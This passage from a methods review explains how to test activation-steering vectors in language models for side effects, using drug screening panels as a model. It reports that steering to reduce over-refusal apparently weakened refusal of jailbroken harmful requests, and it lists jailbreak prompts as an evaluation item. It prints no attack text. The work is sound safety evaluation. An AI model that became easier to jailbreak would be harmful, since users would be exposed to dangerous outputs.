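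Drug regulators let companies choose most of the targets they test. The main exception is hERG, a potassium channel linked to fatal disturbances of heart rhythm, which every new drug must be tested on. In *Analysis of secondary pharmacology assays*, Scott, Dodson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,120 FDA applications and noted how little guidance there was on which targets to test. Companies had tested the histamine 1 receptor most often, 938 times, but the transporter VMAT2 had the highest hit rate, at 42.2 per cent. *The Missing Enzymes* cites an earlier FDA review, which found that companies often did not justify their choice of targets well.

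### Applying the same rules to behaviours

The drug panels are designed to include targets with a known link to harm and close relatives of the intended target, cover the main classes, avoid duplicates and stay within the budget. All of these rules also apply to steering, with some changes.

Linking a behaviour to harm is harder than linking a protein to harm, because steering has no equivalent of decades of patient reports. Refusal of harmful requests is probably the closest counterpart to hERG, because a failure can do serious damage, and Ong and colleagues cite several papers in which steering towards harmless goals, such as an output style, weakened safety behaviours. An item's reputation is a weaker reason to include it when nobody has checked whether that reputation is accurate. In the drug data of Sutherland and colleagues, most of the proposed links between targets and reactions were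 not supported.

The European Medicines Agency asks companies to test proteins that resemble the intended target in structure or function. Kinase drugs are the extreme case, and those in the 85 studies were tested against an average of more than 220 kinases. For a steering vector, the tester can look for behaviours that arise in the same situations as the steered one, or that carelessly chosen contrast pairs would mix up with it. Ong and colleagues showed that similarity between vectors is a poor guide to which behaviours to test.

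Coverage means checking that the panel leaves out no large class of behaviour. Ong and colleagues sorted their 67 behaviours into seven groups: core assistant behaviour, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. A panel that tests nothing from one of these groups has an obvious gap if that group matters to the model's users.

Ong and colleagues found that one pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in side effects. Initiative, examples and explanation rise together when steering makes the model elaborate, and fall together when it makes the model terse. Roche's rule would keep one of these behaviours and drop the rest, which seems right. But about half of the significant side effects remain largely unchanged when this pattern is removed. Harmful-intent detection has little to do with the pattern on the two Gemma models, while refusal follows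 it fairly closely on Qwen2.5-7B. An item can therefore be redundant on one model and informative on another. Safety items, like Roche's three additions, should stay in the panel even if they look statistically redundant.

Adding a behaviour takes less work in a steering test than in a laboratory, where every extra target needs its own assay, because the judge can score each existing text on one more behaviour in a single pass. Adding a set of prompts takes more compute, because the model has to write new answers at every strength. Ong and colleagues needed about 30 to 35 GPU-hours per prompt set for each model. All six sets took roughly 200 GPU-hours per model, or about three for each of the 67 vectors. Dropping a duplicate rubric saves little of this time, but it makes the results easier to read and leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

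### General, control and robust specificity

A panel also needs tests of behaviours both closely and distantly related to the steered one. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) defines "specificity" as the degree to which steering changes only what it is meant to change, and divides it into three kinds. Its main example is a vector that reduces over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

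- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviours stay the same. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- **Robust specificity:** those related behaviours also survive a change in the kind of input. Here, the model should still refuse a harmful request inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safeguards.

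Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight came with some test of general specificity, two with a test of control specificity and none with a test of robust specificity.

They then tested five ways of steering on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built each direction from 256 training examples and used 100 others to choose the layer, position and strength. For over-refusal, they chose the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests that look harmful and compliance with harmful ones. The jailbreak test combined each of 25 jailbreak prompts with each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 cases. A separate model trained to detect harmful content scored the answers.

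The table gives each model's unsteered score out of 100, followed by the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Answers harmless look-alikes | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
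| Gemma-2-2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

General specificity mostly held. The only significant loss came from one method on Qwen, which cut accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 62 to 33 per cent. Control specificity also held in most cases, although one method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 10 points and three lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 7 or 8. Robust specificity failed in all 20 combinations of model and method, as safety under jailbreaks fell each time. In the worst case it fell from 55 to 25, while safety on the plain requests was still 87.

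A second experiment had the same outcome. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory when the two conflict. The steered models answered from memory about as well as before when given no text, but their accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations when given an irrelevant one. In their example, someone asks who won a 1994 basketball championship and supplies a sentence about the 1996 winner, and the steered model names the 1996 winner.

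Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation for the jailbreak result. When they plotted the activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will therefore make it more willing to answer harmful requests with a jailbreak. Adding refused harmful requests to the training examples made little difference, which fits this explanation because those requests had no jailbreak.

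The experiment's design partly explains the contrast between control and robust specificity. The rule for choosing the steering strength considered compliance with plain harmful requests but not the jailbreak score, so settings that badly damaged the former were unlikely to be chosen. The experiment also didn't test a random direction of matching size, so it doesn't show how much of the jailbreak loss comes from these particular vectors and how much any disturbance would cause. Either way, users of the steered model would be exposed to the loss, and a panel with only plain harmful requests would have missed most of it.

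### What existing panels cover

Several groups have published standard tests for steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier ones and adds a new one, SteerScope.

| Panel | Side effects it measures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Fluency and instruction following, for 500 steered concepts | Abilities and safety |
| SteeringSafety | Nine areas of safety | Everyday behaviour outside those areas |
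| FaithSteer-BENCH | Loss of abilities, and reliability under changed conditions, at one strength | Writing quality, safety and other strengths |
| SteerScope | Fluency, instruction following, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, jailbreaks, refusal, social bias and truthfulness | Everyday behaviour, such as asking for missing details |
| 67-behaviour taxonomy | Conduct in seven areas of use, including safety | Jailbreaks, and abilities scored against a correct answer |

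SteerScope is the broadest of the standard benchmarks. It has 15 metrics, though a few, such as the amount of training data needed, describe the steering method rather than its side effects. Yang and colleagues also sensibly limited the compute needed by running quick tests such as MMLU on all 500 concepts and slower ones, such as mathematics and jailbreaks, on 50.

SteerScope and the taxonomy of Ong and colleagues complement each other. A vector could leave every SteerScope score unchanged and still stop the model from asking clarifying questions. It could also pass Ong and colleagues' tests for all 67 behaviours and still make the model easier to jailbreak, which they did not test for.

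Fixed benchmarks are weakest at testing control specificity, because each behaviour has its own set of closely related behaviours. This is especially clear in AxBench, where many concepts resemble "Golden Gate Bridge". Goyal and Daumé object that the goal in AxBench is for the model to bring in the concept even where it makes no sense, which leaves it unclear what the vector should not change.

*The Missing Enzymes* recommends a tiered panel of tests for drugs, and the same approach is practical for steering vectors. Every vector goes through the same core tests, so that testers can compare vectors, and each also gets a few tests of behaviours close to the one it targets.

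### Giving each behaviour a chance to appear

Each behaviour on the list needs prompts that give the model a chance to show it. If every prompt is a factual question, the test won't detect that a vector makes the model colder towards upset people. The judge will give low scores for empathy with and without steering, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, each with 16 prompts, and ran every vector on all of them.

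| Prompt set | Example | A behaviour it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A request to book a flight, with no details | Asking for clarification |
| Coding | A function that crashes on some inputs | Persistence in debugging |
| Document | A passage on tardigrades and a question about it | Keeping to the source |
| Emotional support | A furious complaint about an app that lost the user's work | Calming the user |
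| Creative | A scene in which an astronaut finds a strange object | Rich description |
| Borderline harmful | A question about password attacks from a self-described security tester | Refusal, and recognising possible harm |

Each prompt had to give the model a chance to show a behaviour without naming that behaviour. A good prompt for refusal makes refusing a reasonable option but does not ask for it. The borderline set also includes harmless requests, so it can show whether the model refuses too much as well as too little.

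Ong and colleagues screened each candidate set before using it. Steering a behaviour had to change that behaviour's score on the prompts, and the change had to be at least 1.5 times the largest change in any other behaviour. This removes sets on which all the behaviours seem to change together. It might also remove prompts that provoke unusually strong side effects, which would make the published figures somewhat too low.

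The six sets do not cover all 67 behaviours equally well. Tutoring is one of the seven groups but has no set of its own. One tutoring behaviour, changing an explanation after a learner says the first one failed, has few chances to appear in the sets.

Averaging over prompt sets can also hide an effect that appears in only one of them. Suppose a vector lowers refusal by 0.6 points on the judge's four-point scale for borderline requests and doesn't change it elsewhere. The average drop over six sets of equal size is 0.1 points, about the smallest effect that Ong and colleagues could detect. A tester should therefore report the relevant set separately. That set will need more than 16 prompts, because differences between sets were hard to reproduce. On Gemma-3-4B, they correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the data.

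The unsteered score must also leave room for steering to raise or lower it. Gemma-2-2B scored zero on the mathematics test of Goyal and Daumé before any steering, mainly because it did not follow the required answer format, so the test could not have shown a loss. Goyal and Daumé marked the answers again with more lenient rules and found similar scores with and without steering. A tester can catch this problem early by running the whole panel on the unsteered model.

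### A panel for a conciseness vector

Suppose a company wants a customer assistant to give shorter answers and has built a vector for this. A panel of 12 items might look like this:

| Item | Prompts | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Academic knowledge | Multiple-choice questions | Shows whether knowledge is intact when answer length plays no role |
| 2. Mathematics with written working | School word problems | The model may skip steps that it needs |
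| 3. Fluency | Everyday instructions | Short answers may turn into fragments |
| 4. Completeness | Questions with several parts | Separates concise answers from unfinished ones |
| 5. Apparent expertise | Requests for advice | Earlier work reports this side effect for conciseness |
| 6. Use of examples | Requests for explanation | Represents the whole group of elaborating behaviours |
| 7. Stated uncertainty | Questions with weak or mixed evidence | Caveats are easy to cut |
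| 8. Clarifying questions | Ambiguous requests | The model may guess instead of asking |
| 9. Warnings and referrals | Support requests with a medical or financial risk | The missing sentence may be the important one |
| 10. Answering harmless look-alikes | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | A refusal can be a very short answer |
| 11. Refusing harmful requests | Plain harmful requests | Failure is serious |
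| 12. Refusing under jailbreaks | The requests from item 11 with jailbreaks added | Plain requests can miss a loss of safety |

Items 1 to 3 test general specificity, items 4 to 11 test control specificity, and item 12 tests robust specificity. Items 1 and 2 are more useful together because comparing them can suggest why the model got worse at mathematics. If its mathematics scores fall but its multiple-choice knowledge scores do not, it is probably leaving out its working rather than losing knowledge, and the company could exempt calculations from steering.

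Data from Ong and colleagues support some of these choices. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points and initiative by 0.90, two of the largest side effects on that model. Both behaviours belong to the same pattern of elaboration, so the panel tests the use of examples and leaves out initiative. Steering the same model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty. Steering towards brevity might make it disclose less, but side effects do not always reverse when the steering does, so the panel measures this directly as item 7.

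Some of the changes will be welcome. Anyone who asks for shorter answers expects fewer examples, but probably not fewer warnings. Before the test, the company should write down which changes it wants, which it will tolerate and which would rule the vector out. Otherwise it will be tempted to call every change it finds intended.

Items 1 to 3 and 9 to 12 could form the core of the panel for any vector used in this assistant. Items 4 to 8 were chosen for the conciseness vector, and a warmth vector would need others, such as flattery or agreement with false claims. The panel has no coding items, which is reasonable for a customer assistant but would be a serious gap for a programming tool. It also omits empathy, but the judge could score that on the support prompts from item 9 with little extra work.

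### Harms that nobody listed

A fixed panel finds only the harms that someone expected. In the drug industry, the resulting gaps can last for years. ACE, an enzyme with well-documented links to heart disease and to a dangerous kind of swelling, appeared in only about a third of the screens that *The Missing Enzymes* examined. Standard panels can prolong these gaps, because each new study repeats the same tests and produces no data on the missing targets.

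Developers can also tune a vector to its test panel, intentionally or not. If they try 50 versions and keep the one with the best scores, they have selected for low side effects only on the behaviours in that panel. A larger panel would help with both problems, but it would still leave some behaviours untested.

One remedy is an open-ended review. The tester gives reviewers pairs of answers to the same prompt, one steered and one not, without saying which is which or what the vector is for. The reviewers describe any differences they notice. Some pairs should contain two unsteered answers, to show how often reviewers report differences that steering didn't cause. If reviewers keep reporting the same difference, the tester writes a rubric for it and measures it on new prompts. A language model can review far more pairs than people can, but it may miss the same differences as the judge, so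 people should read at least a sample.

Reviews of this kind often miss rare harms. If a vector causes a harmful answer in 1 per cent of conversations, a sample of 100 pairs has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such answer. A 95 per cent chance requires about 300 pairs, and the reviewer still has to recognise the harm. Reviewers also see only the situations the prompts create, so the prompts should include real user requests where possible.

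The second remedy is to withhold some tests. Someone outside the team that builds the vector chooses a few behaviours and prompt sets, and tests the vector on them once, after the team has finalised the vector and its strength. Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak test worked much like this, since they had tuned only on plain requests. They warn that tuning on jailbreaks may not protect a model against new kinds of attack, so the withheld set should contain jailbreaks of a different type from those in the panel. Once the team changes the vector in response to a withheld test, that test joins the panel and a new one must replace it.

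## Measuring side effects and ruling out noise

After choosing the strength and the panel, a tester steers the model, scores its answers and compares them with unsteered ones. The hard part is deciding which changes are due to the vector's particular direction. Scores vary by chance because a model writes a different answer each time. A large push in any direction can disturb the model, and a judge may misread steered text. The cross-effect matrix of Ong and colleagues is the best available example of how to separate real changes from chance, but other studies check more thoroughly for disturbance and judge error.

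### Building a cross-effect matrix

The matrix has a row for every steered behaviour and a column for every measured one. Ong and colleagues built one each for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, in six steps:

1. **Validate each vector.** A vector qualified if it moved its own behaviour in the intended direction on at least one of the six prompt sets, and did not significantly move it the wrong way on any. Of the 67 vectors, 52 passed on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. Behaviours whose vectors failed stayed in the matrix as columns.
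2. **Find the strengths that leave the text intact.** They took the widest range in which every sampled text passed two checks: its perplexity rose by at most 20 per cent, and it did not repeat itself too much.
3. **Sample.** Each vector ran at five evenly spaced strengths, with four answers to each of 96 prompts at every strength. That makes 1,920 texts per vector.
4. **Score.** The judge rated every text on all 67 behaviours.
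5. **Fit a line for each prompt.** Its slope shows how fast a behaviour's score changes with steering strength.
6. **Average the slopes and test them.** The average over the 96 prompts is one entry in the matrix.

Validation matters because a vector that fails to make a model concise can still have side effects, and those effects are not evidence about the side effects of conciseness.

Here is one entry with invented scores. The steered behaviour is conciseness, the measured behaviour is how openly the model states its uncertainty, and the relative strength runs from −0.04 to 0.04. For one prompt, the average scores of the four answers are:

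| Steering strength α | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (1 to 4) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The slope of the best-fitting line, where ᾱ is the average strength (here zero) and s is the score, is

b = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)² = −0.020 / 0.004 = −5

The range is 0.08 wide, so on this prompt the score falls by 0.4 points from one end to the other. Other prompts give other slopes. Suppose that all 96 average −1.5, with a standard deviation of 5. The entry is then a shift of −1.5 × 0.08 = −0.12 points, and the test statistic is

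t = −1.5 / (5/√96) = −2.94

If steering had no effect, an average this far from zero would occur about four times in 1,000. With a standard deviation of 8 instead of 5, the same shift would give t = −1.84, which could easily be chance.

The test counts prompts, rather than texts, as independent results. Twenty answers to one prompt share that prompt's peculiarities, so a tester who treated all 1,920 texts as independent would be far too confident that the results hold for new prompts.

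A straight-line fit also misses some side effects. In Raj's free-text test, hallucination rose by about the same amount whichever direction the vector pushed, so a line through those scores would be almost flat. Ong and colleagues checked for curvature and found it in 12 to 23 per cent of cases, against the 5 per cent expected by chance, though it was mostly slight. Testers can also compare each end of the range with the unsteered score, which takes no extra effort.

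### Thousands of tests at once

Testing each of 52 vectors on 66 other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B takes 3,432 tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, about 172 of them would be significant even if steering had no side effects. A company testing one vector on a panel of 12 independent items would still have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. An entry would then need a p-value below 0.000015, and many real side effects would miss it. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, which limits the false discovery rate: the expected share of false alarms among the results that a tester reports as real. As *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control* sets it out, the tester sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with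 0.05 × k/M. The largest k that meets its limit sets the cut-off, and every result up to that point counts as significant. With five invented tests:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit (0.05 × k/5) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

Without a correction four results would pass, and with Bonferroni only one.

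On Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 entries passed, which puts the cut-off at about 0.016. The invented entry, at 0.004, would also have passed. Around 56 of the 1,124 could still be false alarms, and the results don't show which ones.

The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. Neither condition is clearly met here, because all the scores for a vector come from the same texts and many move in opposite directions. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* describes Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version, which allows for more general dependence. With 3,432 tests, this version lowers every limit by a factor of about 8.7, so it would mainly remove borderline entries. The large effects look safe, because when Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, at least 99 per cent of the 100 largest effects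 in each half had the same sign in the other.

### How common and how large the side effects are

| Model | Tests | Significant | Median shift (points) | Shifts above half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3,432 | 1,124 (33%) | 0.20 | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3,432 | 1,676 (49%) | 0.25 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,102 | 1,562 (50%) | 0.25 | 22% |

The last two columns cover only the significant entries. On average, each vector significantly changed between 22 and 33 behaviours besides its own. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative changed 36 and the one for detecting harmful intent changed 9. The largest shift on that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative from steering towards clear explanations of policy.

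These shifts are measured from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one. Someone who only steers upwards from zero would see roughly half the shift, so the median side effect in ordinary use is nearer 0.1 points on a four-point scale. That is small for a single behaviour, but a user gets more than 20 such side effects at once. Comparisons between models are less reliable because the limits on how strongly each could be steered with its text left intact differed widely, from 0.008 to 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B and from 0.3 to 0.8 on Qwen.

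The strongest pattern, a contrast between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance, and most of it must come from what steering does to these models. The rubrics could also produce such a pattern, since an answer with more examples will usually score higher on explanation too. Ong and colleagues tested this by scoring unsteered texts on the same 67 behaviours, and found that the strongest pattern in those texts accounted for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance.

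### Is it the vector, or just the push?

A significant entry shows that a behaviour changed under steering, but not that the change required this particular direction. Steering in another direction might have done the same. Drug researchers answer the equivalent question by using a matched inactive compound as a control. *SGC-CAMKK2-1* describes one for an inhibitor of the enzyme CAMKK2. Chemists made two small changes to the inhibitor that removed most of its potency, then screened the resulting control against a panel of related enzymes. It bound significantly to only two of them.

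The most common control for steering is a random direction of the same length as the real vector. If the random direction has much less effect, the vector's length cannot explain the result. Ong and colleagues report that random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. But they checked only six entries, with a single random seed, in matrices that have thousands of entries.

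Random directions are not always this harmless. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model up and down on a measure labelled SOCIAL, and a random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. At the lower strength, the real vector put the measure 23.7 points above the random result when steering up and 17.8 points below it when steering down. Compared with the unsteered model, the vector raised the measure by about 17 points and lowered it by about 24. Without the random control, the vector would have looked better at lowering the measure than at raising it, when the reverse was true. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random directions made some larger Qwen models drift substantially towards English, so the control has to be run again for each model.

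A vector can also have a larger effect than a random direction without that effect being specific to the vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with a vector meant to make them perform a particular task. In Llama, the vector's effect was 0.82, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, its effect was 0.54, well above the 0.18 of a random direction, but three structured directions of the same length scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Vectors for unrelated behaviours are therefore a useful extra control, and anyone with a panel of vectors already has them.

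**Shuffled labels** give a control closer to the real vector. The tester swaps the positive and negative examples in a random half of the contrast pairs before averaging. This control uses the same texts and method as the real vector, so if the real vector has a much larger effect, that effect depends on which example in each pair showed the behaviour.

**Matching on disruption** addresses a weakness of matching on length, since two vectors of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They kept the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities between 0.09 and 0.11. For two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.1 means a shift to probabilities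 of about 71% and 29%. They set the strengths without looking at the behaviour scores. If a vector still has a larger effect than its controls after this matching, the reason is not simply that it is more disruptive.

Luo and colleagues applied this to an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, using 128 questions. They compared it with 320 random directions, 320 directions within the activations' eight main directions of variation, and 320 shuffled ones. The random directions had on average 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect, so a naive test would credit the vector with that share even though almost any equally disruptive direction would produce it. No direction in the first two groups matched the vector's full effect, but four shuffled directions did. That gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, for the shuffled comparison, which is above the limit of 0.01 that they had set in advance.

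The failure says as much about the control as about the vector. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The toy vector from the contrast pairs (2, 5, 1) and (4, 3, −1) shows how this happens. There are four ways to assign signs to two pairs, and two of them give back v or −v. With hundreds of pairs exact copies are rare, but if most of the differences point roughly the same way, so will many shuffled sums. Shuffling shortens the sum, and then the tester scales it back up. Luo and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the spread of the cosines:

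A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out, so adding more data doesn't fix the problem. The rule predicted a spread of 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions.

Drug controls fail in a similar way. *A covalent chemical probe for Chikungunya nsP2 cysteine protease with antialphaviral activity* reports that an earlier "inactive" control strongly blocked the virus in cells, possibly because it broke down into the active drug. Testers who use shuffled labels should publish the cosines with their results. Computing them takes one line of algebra and no further model runs.

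Alignment also limits what passing the test cleanly would show. In the same experiment, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73 per cent of its full effect. Reversing the vector nearly reversed the effect, so direction matters. But many other directions would have worked almost as well. This result comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

Raj ran all three controls at 109 settings, with 20 control directions of each kind per setting. The real vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average.

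| Control | What it rules out | Average shift from the control (points) | Settings where the real vector beat the top of the control range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | The size of the push | 0.1 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | The texts and the recipe | 0.1 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disruption | General disturbance of the output | 0.3 | 92 of 109 |

Shuffled directions had almost no effect on average, yet they were the hardest to beat. The results from Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because a shuffled direction points along the real vector as often as against it, so strong effects in both directions cancel in the average. Cancellation may also help explain why Raj's random directions look so much weaker than those of Luo and colleagues. Raj averaged over steering up and steering down, so a disturbance that raises the score in both cases counts as a gain in one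 and a loss in the other.

Twenty controls per setting are too few for a formal test, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 320 controls, it is about 0.003. A test also needs a positive control, to show that a good vector can pass it. Luo and colleagues used a vector that switches the output from English to French as theirs, and it passed their whole procedure in two models.

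All of these studies used matched controls mainly to check the intended effect. To check for side effects, the tester has to score the controls on the whole panel. This adds less work than it might seem to, because the same random directions can serve for every vector tested at a given layer and level of disruption. A side effect that the controls share still affects users, but comparing against the controls can suggest a fix. If random directions cause the same loss, lowering the strength might help, but a cleaner set of contrast pairs probably won't.

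### When nothing significant turns up

About half to two thirds of the entries in the matrices were not significant. Ong and colleagues treat these as zero, which is convenient for describing a matrix but would be a mistake in a safety test, because their design could typically detect only shifts of at least 0.10 to 0.12 points. Their description suggests that these figures are the smallest observed shifts that would reach significance. If so, the design would miss a true shift of that size about half the time.

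Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, note that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect large enough to matter or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. An equivalence test distinguishes between these cases. The tester sets a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and then checks whether the data rule out anything bigger in either direction. They do if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin in advance, since anyone who picks it afterwards can make almost any result pass.

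Suppose the margin is 0.10 points either way and the noise is the same as in the worked entry. Three behaviours might come out like this:

| Observed shift | 90% interval | Significant change? | Inside the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 | No | Yes | Any change is too small to matter |
| −0.06 | −0.13 to 0.01 | No | No | Unresolved |
| −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.05 | Yes | No | A side effect, perhaps a substantial one |

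An ordinary significance test would have given the same result for the first two behaviours. If the margin were 0.20, the third behaviour's change would be both real and tolerable.

Showing that a vector is safe takes more data than showing that it does harm. With 96 prompts and this much noise, a behaviour that steering leaves unchanged would pass only 57 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent takes about 140 prompts. A vector counts as safe on a 12-item panel only if all 12 items pass. If the items were independent and each passed 80 per cent of the time, a harmless vector would pass the whole panel only 7 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 260 prompts per item.

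Often only a change for the worse matters, so a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, is enough. Raj's loss budgets work this way. Luo and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check whether their anti-sycophancy vectors made models more truthful or just more likely to disagree. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. Steering helped the model correct mistaken users in all four combinations of model and scoring method. But in three of the four, performance when the user was right fell by more than the margin they had set, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

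Drug regulators apply a standard margin, treating two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Behaviour scores have no standard margin, and the right one depends on the behaviour. A drop of 0.1 points in the average score for using examples hardly matters, but the same drop for refusing harmful requests could mean that one answer in 30 went from the top of the scale to the bottom.

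For behaviours like that, a tester should also look at the worst cases. Luo and colleagues tested the seventh-worst of their 128 questions. The average score rose by 4.2, but the score on that question fell by 1.5, which was no better than the controls. They don't know how often this test would miss a real difference, so the result is a lack of evidence for the vector, not evidence against it.

### Answer length

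A judge that gives long answers higher scores could produce the elaborate-against-terse pattern by itself, because any vector that lengthened answers would raise many scores together. The vectors that load most heavily on the pattern also change answer length the most, with a correlation of about 0.93.

Ong and colleagues therefore measured how each score depends on length in unsteered text, subtracted that effect from the steered scores and rebuilt the matrix. The pattern's share of the variance rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, to between 71 and 76 per cent. This is good evidence against a simple bias towards long answers, although the correction assumes that length affects the judge's scores in the same way for steered and unsteered text.

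Whether a tester should correct for length depends on the purpose of the test. Giving an example takes extra words, so some of the length is part of the behaviour. The uncorrected score is the one to use when deciding whether to deploy a vector, because it measures the effect users get. The corrected score is more useful for working out why a behaviour changed.

### Errors by the judge

None of the statistics above protects against a judge that is consistently wrong, and adding prompts only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when a judge was substantially biased, confidence intervals that were not corrected for its errors never contained the true value.

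Errors that change with steering distort a comparison more than steady ones, which affect steered and unsteered text alike. Suppose 60 per cent of answers contain a proper warning, with or without steering. The judge detects 90 per cent of the warnings and wrongly credits 10 per cent of the answers that have none, so it reports 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. Under a conciseness vector the warnings are shorter, and the judge detects only 75 per cent of them. The reported rate falls nine points to 49 per cent, although the true rate has not changed.

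In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows how badly a judge's errors can distort a comparison, using the same judge as Ong and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B, and two of the models they steered. The judge marked the models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the judge's marks put it 11.5 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3 12B's answers. Marking biology is a different task from rating empathy or initiative, and a steered model differs less from its unsteered self than two models do from each other, so the errors in a steering test may well be smaller, but nobody has measured them.

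The remedy is to have people label a sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to correct the judge's scores. If q₁ is the share of real cases that the judge spots, q₀ is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves uncredited, and p is the rate it reports, the corrected rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the steered answers in the example, the formula gives (0.49 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.60, which is the true rate. This works only if people have labelled steered answers. If q₁ comes from unsteered text, the formula gives 0.49 and the false loss remains. Fiedler found the same problem in the biology data, where a correction that used one set of error rates for both models gave an estimate of 21.8 points in the wrong direction. A different method, with separate labels for each model, got the sign right but overstated the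 gap at 13.7 points.

Human checks in steering research are still modest. Ong and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings on the 15 behaviours most important to their results, using 20 texts for each, and set a rank correlation of 0.70 as the pass mark. Four behaviours passed: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. Across all 15, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. One author produced all the ratings by correcting a language model's drafts. With 20 texts, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the 11 failures don't prove that the judge is poor on those behaviours. But its scores on them lack support from human ratings, and a high correlation with a second language model can't replace that support.

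Luo and colleagues ran a stronger check, in which three people independently rated 1,368 answers and all agreed on whether each one was true. The automatic judge, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ratings, short of the 0.80 they had required. They based their main conclusions on the human ratings and treated the judge's as exploratory. By the human ratings, steering helped DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct mistaken users, raising its rate of correct answers by 17 percentage points, but produced no reliable gain for Qwen3-14B.

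Few testers can afford human ratings for a whole panel of behaviours. A small budget is best spent on the few behaviours that could rule the vector out, with raters labelling equal numbers of steered and unsteered answers without being told which is which.

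## Side effects on writing quality and ability

Testing whether a steering vector is worth using requires comparing it with a prompt as well as with matched controls, because a developer who wants shorter or friendlier answers can ask for them in the prompt. Prompts have mostly done better than steering vectors on writing quality and general ability.

### Early studies

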